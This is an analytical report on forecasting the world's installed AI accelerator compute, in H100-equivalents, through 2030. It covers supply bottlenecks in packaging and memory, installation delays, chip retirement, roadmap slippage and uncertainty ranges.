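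A single TPU can also appear in several companies' figures. Anthropic rents 600,000 of its one million TPUs from Google Cloud, so those chips (1.4 million H100e) count among Broadcom's shipments, Google's fleet and Anthropic's total. Counting each chip once, under the company that designed it, avoids this. Forecasters can also undercount TPUs by inferring their number from Google's capital spending, which would miss the ones Anthropic buys directly. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom is shipping Ironwood chips for Anthropic as well as for Google.

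Differences between companies' fiscal calendars cause a less obvious error. Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from August to October 2025, while Broadcom's third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in August 2026. The two quarters have the same name but are nine months apart, about as long as new compute takes to double. Epoch AI converts sales to calendar quarters by assuming that each company sells at a constant rate within its own quarter, which slightly misdates sales when they are growing fast.

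Comparisons can also mislead when the figures use different number formats. StorageReview described the TPU 8t pod as having nearly three times the compute of an Ironwood pod, but that compares 121 exaFLOP/s at FP4 with 42.5 exaFLOP/s at FP8. If the 8t runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, its pod has about 1.4 times the compute of an Ironwood pod at FP8.

Finally, a company may not have sold all the chips it has made. Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, and earlier that year it wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that export controls had stopped it from selling to China. Both groups would appear in a count based on factory output but not in one based on revenue.

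### The inputs that all four makers share

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon need the same three inputs for their chips: wafers of advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC's advanced packaging, known as CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates how much of each the four designers used in 2025:

| Input | Four designers' share | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 58.5% |
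| High-bandwidth memory, by value | about 90% | 69.3% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nanometres) | about 10% | 7.4% |

A separate Epoch AI analysis leads to the same conclusion. It estimates that the four designers use more than 90% of advanced packaging and memory but only 12% of logic wafers. They could take more wafers from phone and laptop chips if they paid enough, since Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. There is little packaging or memory left to take from other buyers.

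One maker can therefore gain HBM at another's expense. After the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, Chinese designers' use of it fell sharply, and much of that supply went to American designers. Nvidia's share of all HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, partly for this reason and partly because the B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100.

The scarcest input also changes over time. At the end of 2024, the four designers used 98% of packaging capacity. TSMC then roughly doubled its packaging capacity, and the designers' share fell to 84% by the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds to more than 90%. A forecast based only on packaging would have been right about the start of 2025 but probably too high by the end of the year.

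### Setting the total and dividing it

A supply forecast starts from the scarce input and works towards chips:

**total H100e = CoWoS wafers × share used for AI accelerators × H100e per wafer**

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. Industry reports collected by Epoch AI put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it totals about 1.03 million wafers for 2026, compared with 660,000 for 2025. If 85% of the 2026 capacity goes to AI accelerators, that is about 880,000 wafers.

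Past sales give the last factor, H100e per wafer. The four designers sold about 8.8 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Chips are packaged about two months before they are sold, so these used roughly 375,000 wafers, an average of about 23 H100e each. At that rate, 2026 capacity would yield about 21 million H100e, close to the 22 million that a $600 billion budget would buy.

Packaging capacity grows about 1.6-fold in 2026, so output can grow 2.5-fold, as the trend implies, only if compute per wafer also grows about 1.6-fold. Output would then reach 33 million H100e. Compute per wafer should rise, because the older Hopper chips have mostly left the mix and Rubin has entered it. Sales in 2026 will be slightly lower than output, because chips packaged in November and December will mostly reach customers in 2027.

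Memory has to be calculated separately because chips differ widely in how much they use. The table shows how much HBM each chip has per H100e, and how much compute a billion gigabytes of HBM would support if it all went into that type of chip.

| Chip | HBM per H100e | H100e from a billion GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 114 GB | 9 million |
| Google TPUv7 | 82 GB | 12 million |
| AMD MI455X | 44 GB | 23 million |
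| Nvidia Rubin | 33 GB | 31 million |

The total therefore depends on who gets the memory. FP8 speed exaggerates the difference for inference, and the chips use different generations of HBM that suppliers can't swap freely. But a forecaster can't fix a total in H100e first and divide it afterwards. The division has to come earlier, in wafers and gigabytes:

**maker's H100e = total input × maker's share ÷ input per chip × H100e per chip**

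The shares of packaging capacity used by all makers, including those outside the four, must add up to 100%. Separate forecasts often add up to more, because each comes from an analyst who follows one company and expects it to do well. If the forecasts for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon implied shares of 70%, 25%, 10% and 10%, the total would be 115%, and a forecaster would have to scale them down or find evidence of extra capacity.

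The 2025 shares are a reasonable starting point. Nvidia used about two-thirds of the packaging that went to the four designers that year. The same split of 880,000 wafers in 2026 would give Nvidia about 590,000 and the other three 290,000. Forecasters can then adjust the shares using reported bookings. Tom's Hardware cited a report that MediaTek had booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for its part of the TPU programme and could reach 150,000 by 2027. Those 150,000 wafers would be about half of what Nvidia's three rivals would get in 2026, so TSMC would have to add capacity or give other customers less.

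Moving memory between makers has a similar effect. Shifting 100 million gigabytes from Rubin to the TPUv7 would reduce Nvidia's total by 3.1 million H100e and increase Google's by 1.2 million. A forecaster who raised Google's figure but left Nvidia's unchanged would record a gain of 1.2 million, although the world total had fallen by 1.9 million.

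## Projecting installed compute to 2030

Each year's supply adds to the accelerators already in service. To get from annual supply to the compute that exists in 2030, a forecaster keeps a running account in H100e:

**stock at year end = stock a year earlier + chips sold − chips retired**

**installed compute = stock − chips delivered but not yet running**

The starting point is fairly firm. Epoch AI published quarterly sales estimates in January 2026, and it later put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Together they give these annual figures:

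| Year | Sold, million H100e | Growth | Total sold to date, million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6-fold | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1-fold | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 13 | 2.5-fold | about 20 |

At the end of 2025, about two-thirds of all the compute ever sold was less than a year old. Installation delays therefore have a large effect on installed compute, while retirements have little.

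### The delay between sale and operation

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) accounts for the delay between a chip's sale and its operation by counting only chips sold by an earlier date as running. With a one-quarter delay, the compute operating at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by year-end. With a two-quarter delay, it is about 12 million.

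There is little evidence on how long the delay lasts. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, who still has to build the server and deliver it. The full delay may therefore be longer than CoreWeave's figure, and one quarter is only a working assumption.

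If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and the delay is *d* years, then:

**installed compute = stock × g⁻ᵈ**

If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-quarter delay reduces installed compute by 20% and a two-quarter delay reduces it by 37%. At 1.5-fold growth, the same delays reduce it by 10% and 18%. A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate, but a lengthening delay lowers it. If the delay went from one quarter to two during a year when the stock grew 2.5-fold, installed compute would grow only twofold.

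In the spring of 2026 the delay between delivery and installation was probably short. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, in the Hindustan Times, quoted Ivan Chiam, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, as saying there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction. Buyers in that position install chips as they arrive. But data centres could become scarcer than chips. According to a count cited in the same article, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Epoch AI also warns that buyers may never deploy some of the chips they have received.

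### How long chips stay in service

Epoch AI calls the lifetime of AI hardware "a matter of controversy". The disagreement is more about when owners will decide chips are no longer worth running than about when the chips will break.

The argument for retiring chips early is that newer ones provide more compute for the same electricity. If a site draws twice the rated power of its chips, a gigawatt can run about 0.7 million H100e of H100s or about 1.9 million H100e of Rubins. An owner who cannot get more power could therefore get more than two and a half times the compute from the same site by replacing H100s with Rubins.

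Rental prices are the main evidence that chips will stay in service for a long time. The price of renting an H100 rose by about 30% between November 2025 and April 2026, according to Hindustan Times, because customers who couldn't get newer chips took older ones. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel discusses why an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. Nvidia also reports that customers are renewing Hopper rentals at higher prices. All of this evidence comes from a period when chips were scarcer than power. If power becomes scarcer than chips, owners will have a stronger reason to retire old chips.

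Growth decides how much the dispute matters. If sales grow by a factor *g* a year, chips older than *L* years make up a share *g⁻ᴸ* of everything ever sold:

| Annual growth | Retired after 3 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2-fold | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 20% | 9% |

At 2.5-fold annual growth, assuming that accelerators last three years instead of six lowers the estimated stock by six percentage points, much less than the error in the sales estimates. At 1.5-fold growth, it lowers the stock by 21 points. A forecaster can therefore ignore retirement for 2026 and 2027, but not in a scenario where growth slows sharply before 2030.

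### How fast sales have grown

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimated that it had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The January estimate fitted a single line to quarterly sales from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. It therefore averaged the H100 rush of 2023, when sales grew about sixfold, with the slower years that followed. The October estimate treated the rush separately.

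Gaps in the data probably pushed the January figure up as well. Epoch AI's sales table has no entries for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI judged the effect on growth to be minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for about a quarter of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year. Nvidia and Google together sold 3.1 times as much compute in 2024 as in 2023. The table above shows a 4.1-fold rise, but it treats the other three makers as having sold nothing in 2023.

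Two later pieces of evidence favour Epoch AI's suggestion that any recent slowing reflects a lull between chip generations. First, Li found that the total FP8 compute of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. This implies a stock of about 32 million H100e and sales of about 12 million in the first half of 2026. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the second half would add about 19 million, for roughly 30 million in 2026. Second, Nvidia sold roughly 2,600 Rubin racks in their first quarter on sale, adding about 1.6 million H100e, more than a third of what the company sold in the previous quarter.

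Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still gives the older growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, with a stock of 17.1 million H100e, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The lower stock probably reflects sales data that did not yet cover all of late 2025. If sales grew 3.3-fold a year from 13 million H100e in 2025, the stock would reach 7.3 billion H100e by the end of 2030, more than three times the result at 2.5-fold.

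### Carrying the trend to 2030

The table assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 and that no chips are retired. The spending estimates start from the 2026 money check, in which $600 billion bought about 22 million H100e, or $27,000 per H100e in a finished data centre, and assume that performance per dollar improves 49% a year. The power estimates start from about one million H100e per gigawatt for chips sold in 2026 and assume that this improves 40% a year.

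| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold, million H100e | 13 | 33 | 81 | 203 | 508 | 1,270 |
| Stock at year end, million H100e | 20 | 53 | 134 | 337 | 845 | 2,110 |
| Spending, $ trillion | – | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Power to run the stock, GW | 30 | 63 | 121 | 224 | 409 | 740 |

If the trend continues, the total will reach about 2.1 billion H100e at the end of 2030, with about 1.7 billion in operation if the delay is still one quarter. Sales in 2030 would be equivalent to two million Vera Rubin racks, or about 39,000 a week. In March 2026, Huang described Nvidia's capacity for these racks as thousands a week.

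This path fails the power check because it needs 740 gigawatts in 2030, well above the AI Futures Project's 435, the highest published projection for that year. In 2030 alone, builders would have to add about 330 gigawatts of data centres, eleven times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw. Even if FLOP per watt improved 60% a year instead of 40%, the stock would still need about 510 gigawatts, more than the highest projection.

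The money check is less clear-cut. Spending on this path grows about 68% a year, no faster than the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 70% a year. The difficulty is the amount, because $7 trillion a year would be more than 6% of the world's economic output, based on Epoch AI's figure of almost 1% for $1 trillion. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, outside investors or new revenue.

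New revenue is the best argument for the trend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But one company's growth from a small base is weak evidence that the whole industry can support $7 trillion of investment a year. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The trend here is slower, but it reaches the same limit a few years later.

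Compute per dollar and compute per watt improve at similar rates, so the spending and power needed to stay on the trend also grow at similar rates. Continuing the trend would require $2.5 trillion a year and 224 gigawatts by 2028, which makes it a fair guide to 2027 but a poor one to 2030.

### A path built from the roadmap

The alternative is to project the speed of each chip and the number of chips separately. If the forecast counts dies instead of packages, the result doesn't depend on whether Rubin Ultra has two dies or four.

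The path uses the average speed of the Nvidia dies sold each year, which lags behind that of the newest die. The table assumes that Rubin makes up 10% of the dies Nvidia sells in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 90% in 2028, when the first Feynman dies make up the rest. For 2029 and 2030, it uses the cautious projection, in which speed grows 1.6-fold a year, and assumes that the average die sold is one year behind that projection.

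| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Nvidia die sold, FP8 petaFLOP/s | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 14 | 22.5 |
| Gain on the previous year | – | 2.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Gain assumed for all makers | – | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold |

Google's and Amazon's FP8 speeds rise less abruptly than Nvidia's, so the last row smooths the jump in 2027. The gains multiply to 6.7-fold over four years, or 1.6-fold a year, the same as the long-run trend. The roadmap mostly changes the timing, bringing much of the gain forward to 2027 and leaving 2028 weak because Rubin Ultra has the same speed per die as Rubin.

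The number of dies is harder to project. Packaging capacity grows about 1.6-fold in 2026. AI 2027 assumes that chip production keeps growing 1.65-fold a year through 2027 and about 1.25-fold a year after that, as the supply of advanced wafers becomes a constraint. The next table starts from 30 million H100e sold in 2026 and shows the result for three rates of growth in the number of dies after that year.

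| Growth in dies a year, after 2026 | Sold in 2030, million H100e | Stock, end of 2030 | Spending in 2030 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.5 billion | $1.1 trillion | 240 GW |
| 1.25-fold | 490 | 1.0 billion | $2.7 trillion | 400 GW |
| 1.65-fold | 1,490 | 2.4 billion | $8.3 trillion | 840 GW |

Every row uses the same roadmap speeds, yet the stock varies almost fivefold. The last row is slightly above the trend. Extending 2.5-fold growth to 2030 therefore means assuming that the number of dies keeps growing by more than 1.5-fold every year until then.

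The middle row is the most plausible, although its 2027 figure would be hard to reach. It assumes makers will sell 75 million H100e that year. At Rubin's cost of about $21,000 per H100e, the data centres would cost about $1.6 trillion, twice the roughly $800 billion for 2026's 30 million H100e at the average cost used above. If spending grew 70% instead, it would buy about 66 million H100e, and the number of dies would rise by only about 10% because much of the budget would go on Rubin's higher price per die.

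On the middle path, retirements matter more for power than for compute. By the end of 2030, chips sold in 2027 or earlier would provide 13% of installed compute but use almost 30% of its electricity. Retiring all chips after three years could free more than 110 gigawatts for newer chips while giving up an eighth of total FLOP/s. A forecast limited by power should therefore include retirements, even where a sales forecast can omit them.

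A lower projection assumes that spending stops growing. Epoch AI notes that the stock could still rise for years if capital spending stayed flat, because each year's money buys better chips. If buyers spent the same $800 billion every year after 2026 and performance per dollar rose 49% a year, the stock would reach about 0.4 billion H100e by the end of 2030. With gains of 30% a year, it would reach 0.3 billion, at least fourteen times the stock of 2025.

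### Published projections

Most published projections use a different year or unit, so the table converts them to H100e at the end of 2030. The conversions assume 2.5 million H100e per gigawatt, the average that the middle roadmap path reaches by then. They are approximate, and the AI 2027 row measures H100e by total processing performance rather than FP8 speed.

| Projection | Basis | H100e, end of 2030 |
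|---|---|---|
| Sales trend | 2.5-fold growth a year | 2.1 billion |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 GW | about 1.1 billion |
| Roadmap path | number of dies up 1.25-fold a year | 1.0 billion |
| *Europe 2031* | about 300 GW | about 0.75 billion |
| AI 2027, extended | 100 million at end of 2027, then 1.25-fold production and 1.35-fold efficiency | about 0.65 billion |
| Flat spending after 2026 | 49% more performance per dollar each year | 0.4 billion |
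| IEA | AI-focused electricity use triples from 2025 to 2030 | about 0.25 billion in use |

Romeo Dean's compute forecast in AI 2027 splits growth into two factors. Chip efficiency, defined as performance per unit of die area, improves 1.35-fold a year, which extends Epoch AI's historical trend. Production, defined as the total area of AI chips made, grows 1.65-fold a year. The stock therefore grows about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

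Dean derived the 1.65 by looking for the scarcest input. He judged that wafers would not limit production before 2028, because AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre lines in 2023. Even if accelerator production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the tighter limits. He expected suppliers of both to double raw capacity each year, then lowered the growth rate because newer chips are harder to make. For example, memory makers have to stack 16 layers instead of 8.

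Dean's efficiency figure relies on a guess that Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100. Rubin is actually about four times as fast in FP16 and nearly nine times as fast in FP8. His estimate of 100 million H100e for 2027 is lower than the trend's 134 million and the roadmap path's 125 million, partly because he assumed a smaller gain from Rubin than the FP8 gain those two paths use.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 435 gigawatts for 2030 is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in the compute forecast. Dean expects AI data centres to need 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 62 a year later, an addition of 33. If additions then grew 1.25-fold each year, in line with his forecast of production growth after 2027, the total would reach only about 220 gigawatts in 2030. Reaching 435 gigawatts would require additions averaging 124 gigawatts a year. Chips that draw more power could explain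 a small part of the difference, but most would have to come from much faster growth in production.

*Europe 2031* starts from the 435-gigawatt estimate but expects a slower rise, to about 370 gigawatts a year later. It attributes this to the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Their check on this limit has three steps:

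- By 2031 the world will have about 700 EUV machines.
- From 2026 onwards, those machines could make chips that would draw 780 to 870 gigawatts if every wafer went to AI.
- If half of the capacity went to AI, the total would be 390 to 430 gigawatts.

The forecast adds about 340 gigawatts to the 30 at the start of 2026, which fits under the halved limit. That limit assumes that AI chips' share averages one-half over the period. At 40%, the limit falls to between 310 and 350 gigawatts, and the forecast barely fits. The four largest designers used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so averaging one-half would require AI chips to displace a large share of phone and laptop chips within a few years. Memory makers also use EUV machines, and AI chips need more memory each year.

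These projections also aren't fully independent. *Europe 2031* bases its slowdown on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project and takes its estimate of EUV capacity from Dylan Patel. Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030 and doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States. By contrast, the IEA's lower figure for 2030 depends partly on shortages of grid connections and electrical equipment.

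In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028. They cite Epoch AI, so the 20 million figure is probably in H100e and from the end of 2025. By August the stock was already well above 30 million. Doubling every nine months from 20 million at the end of 2025 gives 320 million by the end of 2028, so they seem to have applied a current growth rate to an outdated count.

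Energy researchers' projections are far lower. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that the electricity use of the six largest data-centre operators will rise from about 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030. The upper end equals an average draw of 34 gigawatts, while the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could already draw about 30 gigawatts at full load. The six operators don't own all of those chips, and few run at full load all year, but the projection is hard to reconcile with several more years of purchases on the scale of 2026.

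The paper supports its range by comparing it with the IEA's earlier projection that all data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. It assumes that very large sites use 70% of that electricity and that the six operators account for 40% of those sites' use, which gives 265 terawatt-hours. This agreement is weak support, because the result depends on the IEA's total and two assumed shares. Even if AI chip sales follow the flat-spending case, the installed chips would have a combined rated power of about 200 gigawatts in 2030. The IEA's total would cover their use only if they ran at about half their rated power and all other data centres used no electricity.

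## Allowing for delays and building uncertainty ranges

The roadmap path to 2030 assumes that makers ship their chips on the announced dates and at the announced speeds. Slippage, the gap between what a roadmap announced and what shipped, can affect any term in the sum of units and speeds. A chip can arrive late, its volume can grow slowly, its specification can change, or its maker can cancel or rename it.

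### Recent cases of slippage

Blackwell arrived about three months late. In May 2024 Huang expected production to ramp up in the quarter ending that October. In August Nvidia said it had changed Blackwell's mask, the template a factory uses to print a chip's circuits, to raise the share of usable chips, and that volume production would start a quarter later than planned. Epoch AI's sales estimates first include B200s in the last quarter of 2024, at about 201,000. The delay probably reduced new compute by less than the missing Blackwells would suggest, because buyers kept taking older chips. Sales of the H100 and H200 reached about 791,000 in the third quarter, the most in any quarter of that year.

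Nvidia kept to its schedule for Rubin, but volume took time to build. Huang presented the system in January 2026, and The Next Platform reported in March that volume shipments were still on schedule for the second half of the year. Nvidia recorded its first Rubin revenue, nearly $20 billion, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A forecaster who treated the January launch as the start of sales would have included Rubin revenue in two quarters that had none.

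Nvidia called Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, which is true in dollars. In packages, Rubin started at about the same pace as Blackwell. The roughly 2,600 racks sold in that quarter hold about 190,000 Rubin packages, compared with Blackwell's 201,000. Rubin started more slowly as a share of sales, making up 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its first quarter, while Blackwell made up roughly a quarter of the value of the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI estimates for late 2024. The two measures do not cover quite the same products, but neither is a reason to assume faster ramps from now on.

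According to Shilov, Nvidia said its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took.

Rubin Ultra is the main example of a changed specification. The report that it had switched from four dies to two came at the end of June 2026, three months after Nvidia last showed the four-die design. Specifications can also improve before launch, as Rubin's memory bandwidth did.

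There was similarly little warning for the Kyber rack. SemiAnalysis reported its delay about three months after Huang demonstrated it on stage. NVIDIA repeated in November that its roadmap was on track, but that statement included no date for Kyber, so a forecaster can't use it to rule out the delay.

The cancelled product, the NVL72x2, joined two of today's racks as a stopgap for Kyber. The News International reported SemiAnalysis's conclusion that Nvidia was left without a "proven solution" for linking more Rubin Ultra packages together. The cancellation does not reduce peak FLOP/s, because the same dies can go into ordinary racks.

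Renaming a product doesn't change the available compute, but it can make the product seem to disappear from a roadmap. Nvidia's roadmap of late 2023 listed an X100 for 2025. The Next Platform first took the X for a code name and later concluded that it was a placeholder for what became Blackwell. A missing product may also return, as the Rubin CPX is expected to, so a missing name is weak evidence of cancellation.

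### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose Nvidia plans to switch all of its output from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin in the middle of a year, so that Rubin makes up half of that year's packages. The speeds announced in March 2025 made Rubin 3.3 times as fast at FP8. If one Blackwell Ultra package counts as 1, the average package sold that year provides:

- on schedule, 0.5 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.15
- three months late, 0.25 × 3.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.575

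The year's compute falls by 27%, although the factories make just as many packages. For a chip that is *r* times as fast as its predecessor:

**share of the year's compute lost = share of output lost × (*r* − 1) ÷ (1 + planned share × (*r* − 1))**

The loss depends on what factories and buyers do during the delay. If the packaging lines stand idle for those three months instead of making Blackwell Ultra, the loss rises to 38%. If buyers spend the money they saved on extra Blackwell Ultras, and Nvidia can make them, the loss shrinks to about 16%, because a Rubin package costs nearly twice as much in a finished rack. When demand exceeds supply, as in 2026, 27% is more realistic than 16%.

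A gradual ramp also reduces the compute lost to a delay. In the roadmap path, Rubin makes up only 10% of the dies Nvidia sells in 2026. If its share is 12% in the third quarter and 28% in the fourth, a three-month delay would cut its share for the year from 10% to 3%, and the year's compute by about 13%.

A single delay has little effect on the 2030 stock. The table applies the 27% loss to the 75 million H100e of sales due in 2027 on the middle roadmap path and leaves later years unchanged.

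| End of year | Stock on schedule, million H100e | Stock after the delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 125 | 105 | −16% |
| 2028 | 256 | 236 | −8% |
| 2029 | 502 | 482 | −4% |
| 2030 | 995 | 975 | −2% |

The stock never recovers the missing 20 million H100e, but it roughly doubles each year, so the shortfall roughly halves each year as a percentage of the total. A delay in 2027 therefore has a large effect on forecasts of available compute for 2027 or 2028, but very little on forecasts for 2030.

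If every product from 2027 onwards arrives three months late, each year's chips are about 11% slower than planned, and the 2030 stock falls by about a tenth. If delays accumulate, so that each generation takes 15 months instead of 12, speed per die grows 1.46-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, and the 2030 stock falls by about a quarter. Volume has a larger effect, since holding the number of dies at its 2026 level would halve the stock.

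### Giving each input a distribution

Forecasting a range instead of a single figure requires a probability distribution over the possible values of each input. Epoch AI's sales data can serve as a model because it gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for most chips, so the true number should fall between those percentiles nine times out of ten. The table shows Epoch AI's unit estimates for the third quarter of 2024.

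| Chip | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 676,000 | 791,000 | 930,000 | 1.4 |
| AMD MI300X | 75,000 | 94,000 | 119,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v5e | 216,000 | 358,000 | 535,000 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 6,250 | 12,500 | 25,000 | 4.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 16,000 | 40,000 | 72,000 | 4.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 125,000 | – | – |

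Nvidia's range is the narrowest because the company discloses the most. The TPU v6e was new that quarter, and its ratio fell to 2.1 a quarter later. Volumes in a chip's first quarter are therefore among the hardest to estimate even afterwards, and roadmap forecasts have to predict them years ahead. Epoch AI calls its Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them too literally. It gives no interval for Trainium2, although its total for that chip turned out to be far too high.

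A lognormal distribution suits units and speeds, because it treats being too high by a given factor as just as likely as being too low by the same factor, and it never produces a negative number of chips. The forecaster can set its spread from the two percentiles:

**standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29**

This gives 0.10 for the H100 and H200, an error of very roughly 10% in a typical quarter, and 0.45 for the TPU v6e, an error of very roughly 50%.

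The next table gives a distribution for each of the five inputs around the middle roadmap path. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The last column shows delivered compute in 2030, as a multiple of the median forecast, if only that input changes.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Delivered compute in 2030 |
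|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units: growth in dies a year after 2026 | 1.0-fold | 1.25-fold | 1.56-fold | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| FLOP/s per unit: growth a year | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.7 to 1.45 |
| Ship date: months between generations | 15 | 12 | 12 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Utilisation in training | 25% | 35% | 45% | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Chip life | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years | 0.9 to 1 |

Nvidia's own guidance provides a check on the first row. The company expects its revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028 (early 2027 to early 2028), according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. If the whole industry's spending grew that fast, it would buy about 68 million H100e in 2027 instead of 75 million, still well inside the range.

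Speed per unit is uncertain even for buildings that already exist, because outsiders often don't know which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that in November Epoch revised the mix of chips it assumed for Huawei's site in Wuhu, which cut its estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Its estimate of the site's power only fell from 199 to 197 megawatts. A week earlier, Epoch had reduced the compute it projected for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39%, partly because it now expected B300s in place of some Rubins.

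The ship date needs a distribution skewed toward delays, because a chip can easily be a year late but is almost never a year early. For the midyear switch to Rubin, suppose the chip has a 55% chance of shipping on time, a 30% chance of being three months late and a 15% chance of missing the year. Average compute across the three outcomes is then 16% below the on-time figure, so a forecaster who enters only the most likely date will overestimate compute on average.

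To combine the inputs, a computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the 2030 figure, and repeats this thousands of times. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. When the inputs are independent and multiplied together, the forecaster can get nearly the same range by squaring the logarithm of each input's factor, adding the squares, and taking the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined factor.

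With these inputs, the installed stock in 2030 ranges from about 0.45 billion to 2.2 billion H100e, with a middle value of 1 billion. Delivered compute also depends on utilisation, so its range is slightly wider, at 0.4 to 2.3 times the middle value. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of dies. Knowing that number exactly would narrow the range for the stock to 0.6 billion to 1.45 billion H100e.

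### Errors that arrive together

The shortcut fails when errors in the inputs share a cause. Epoch AI's median estimates for the H100 and H200 in the four quarters of 2024 add up to 2.67 million chips. If the quarterly errors are independent, an overestimate in one quarter tends to offset an underestimate in another, and the 90% range for the year is about 2.47 million to 2.91 million. But Epoch AI divides revenue by an assumed price in every quarter, so if that price is too high, all four estimates are too low. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is 2.28 million to 3.14 million, about twice as wide.

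Nvidia's own count of Blackwell packages was 18% above Epoch AI's estimate, which suggests that the wider range, which assumes shared errors, is more realistic. The quarterly ranges for the H100 and H200 in 2024 reach about 17% above the median. If the Blackwell ranges were similar, Nvidia's count would be at the edge of the range with shared errors and far outside the range of about 9% that independent errors would give.

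Shortages can also affect several makers at once, because TSMC has about 90% of its market and SK Hynix about 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, according to AI 2027. Suppose the 2027 forecast totals 75 million H100e, the forecast for each maker has a 90% range of plus or minus 40%, and the makers keep their late-2025 shares of 64%, 22%, 5%, 5% and 4%.

| Errors between makers | 90% range for the total, million H100e |
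|---|---|
| Independent | 55 to 95 |
| Half of the variance shared | 49 to 101 |
| Fully shared | 45 to 105 |

The range that assumes independent errors is about a third too narrow if a single packaging or memory shortage drives all the errors. It would be narrower still if Nvidia did not dominate the total. The difference is larger in the tails. In this example, each maker has about an 11% chance of falling 30% short. If one shortage hits them all, the world total has the same 11% chance. A model with independent errors gives only 3.5%, or about one year in thirty instead of one in nine.

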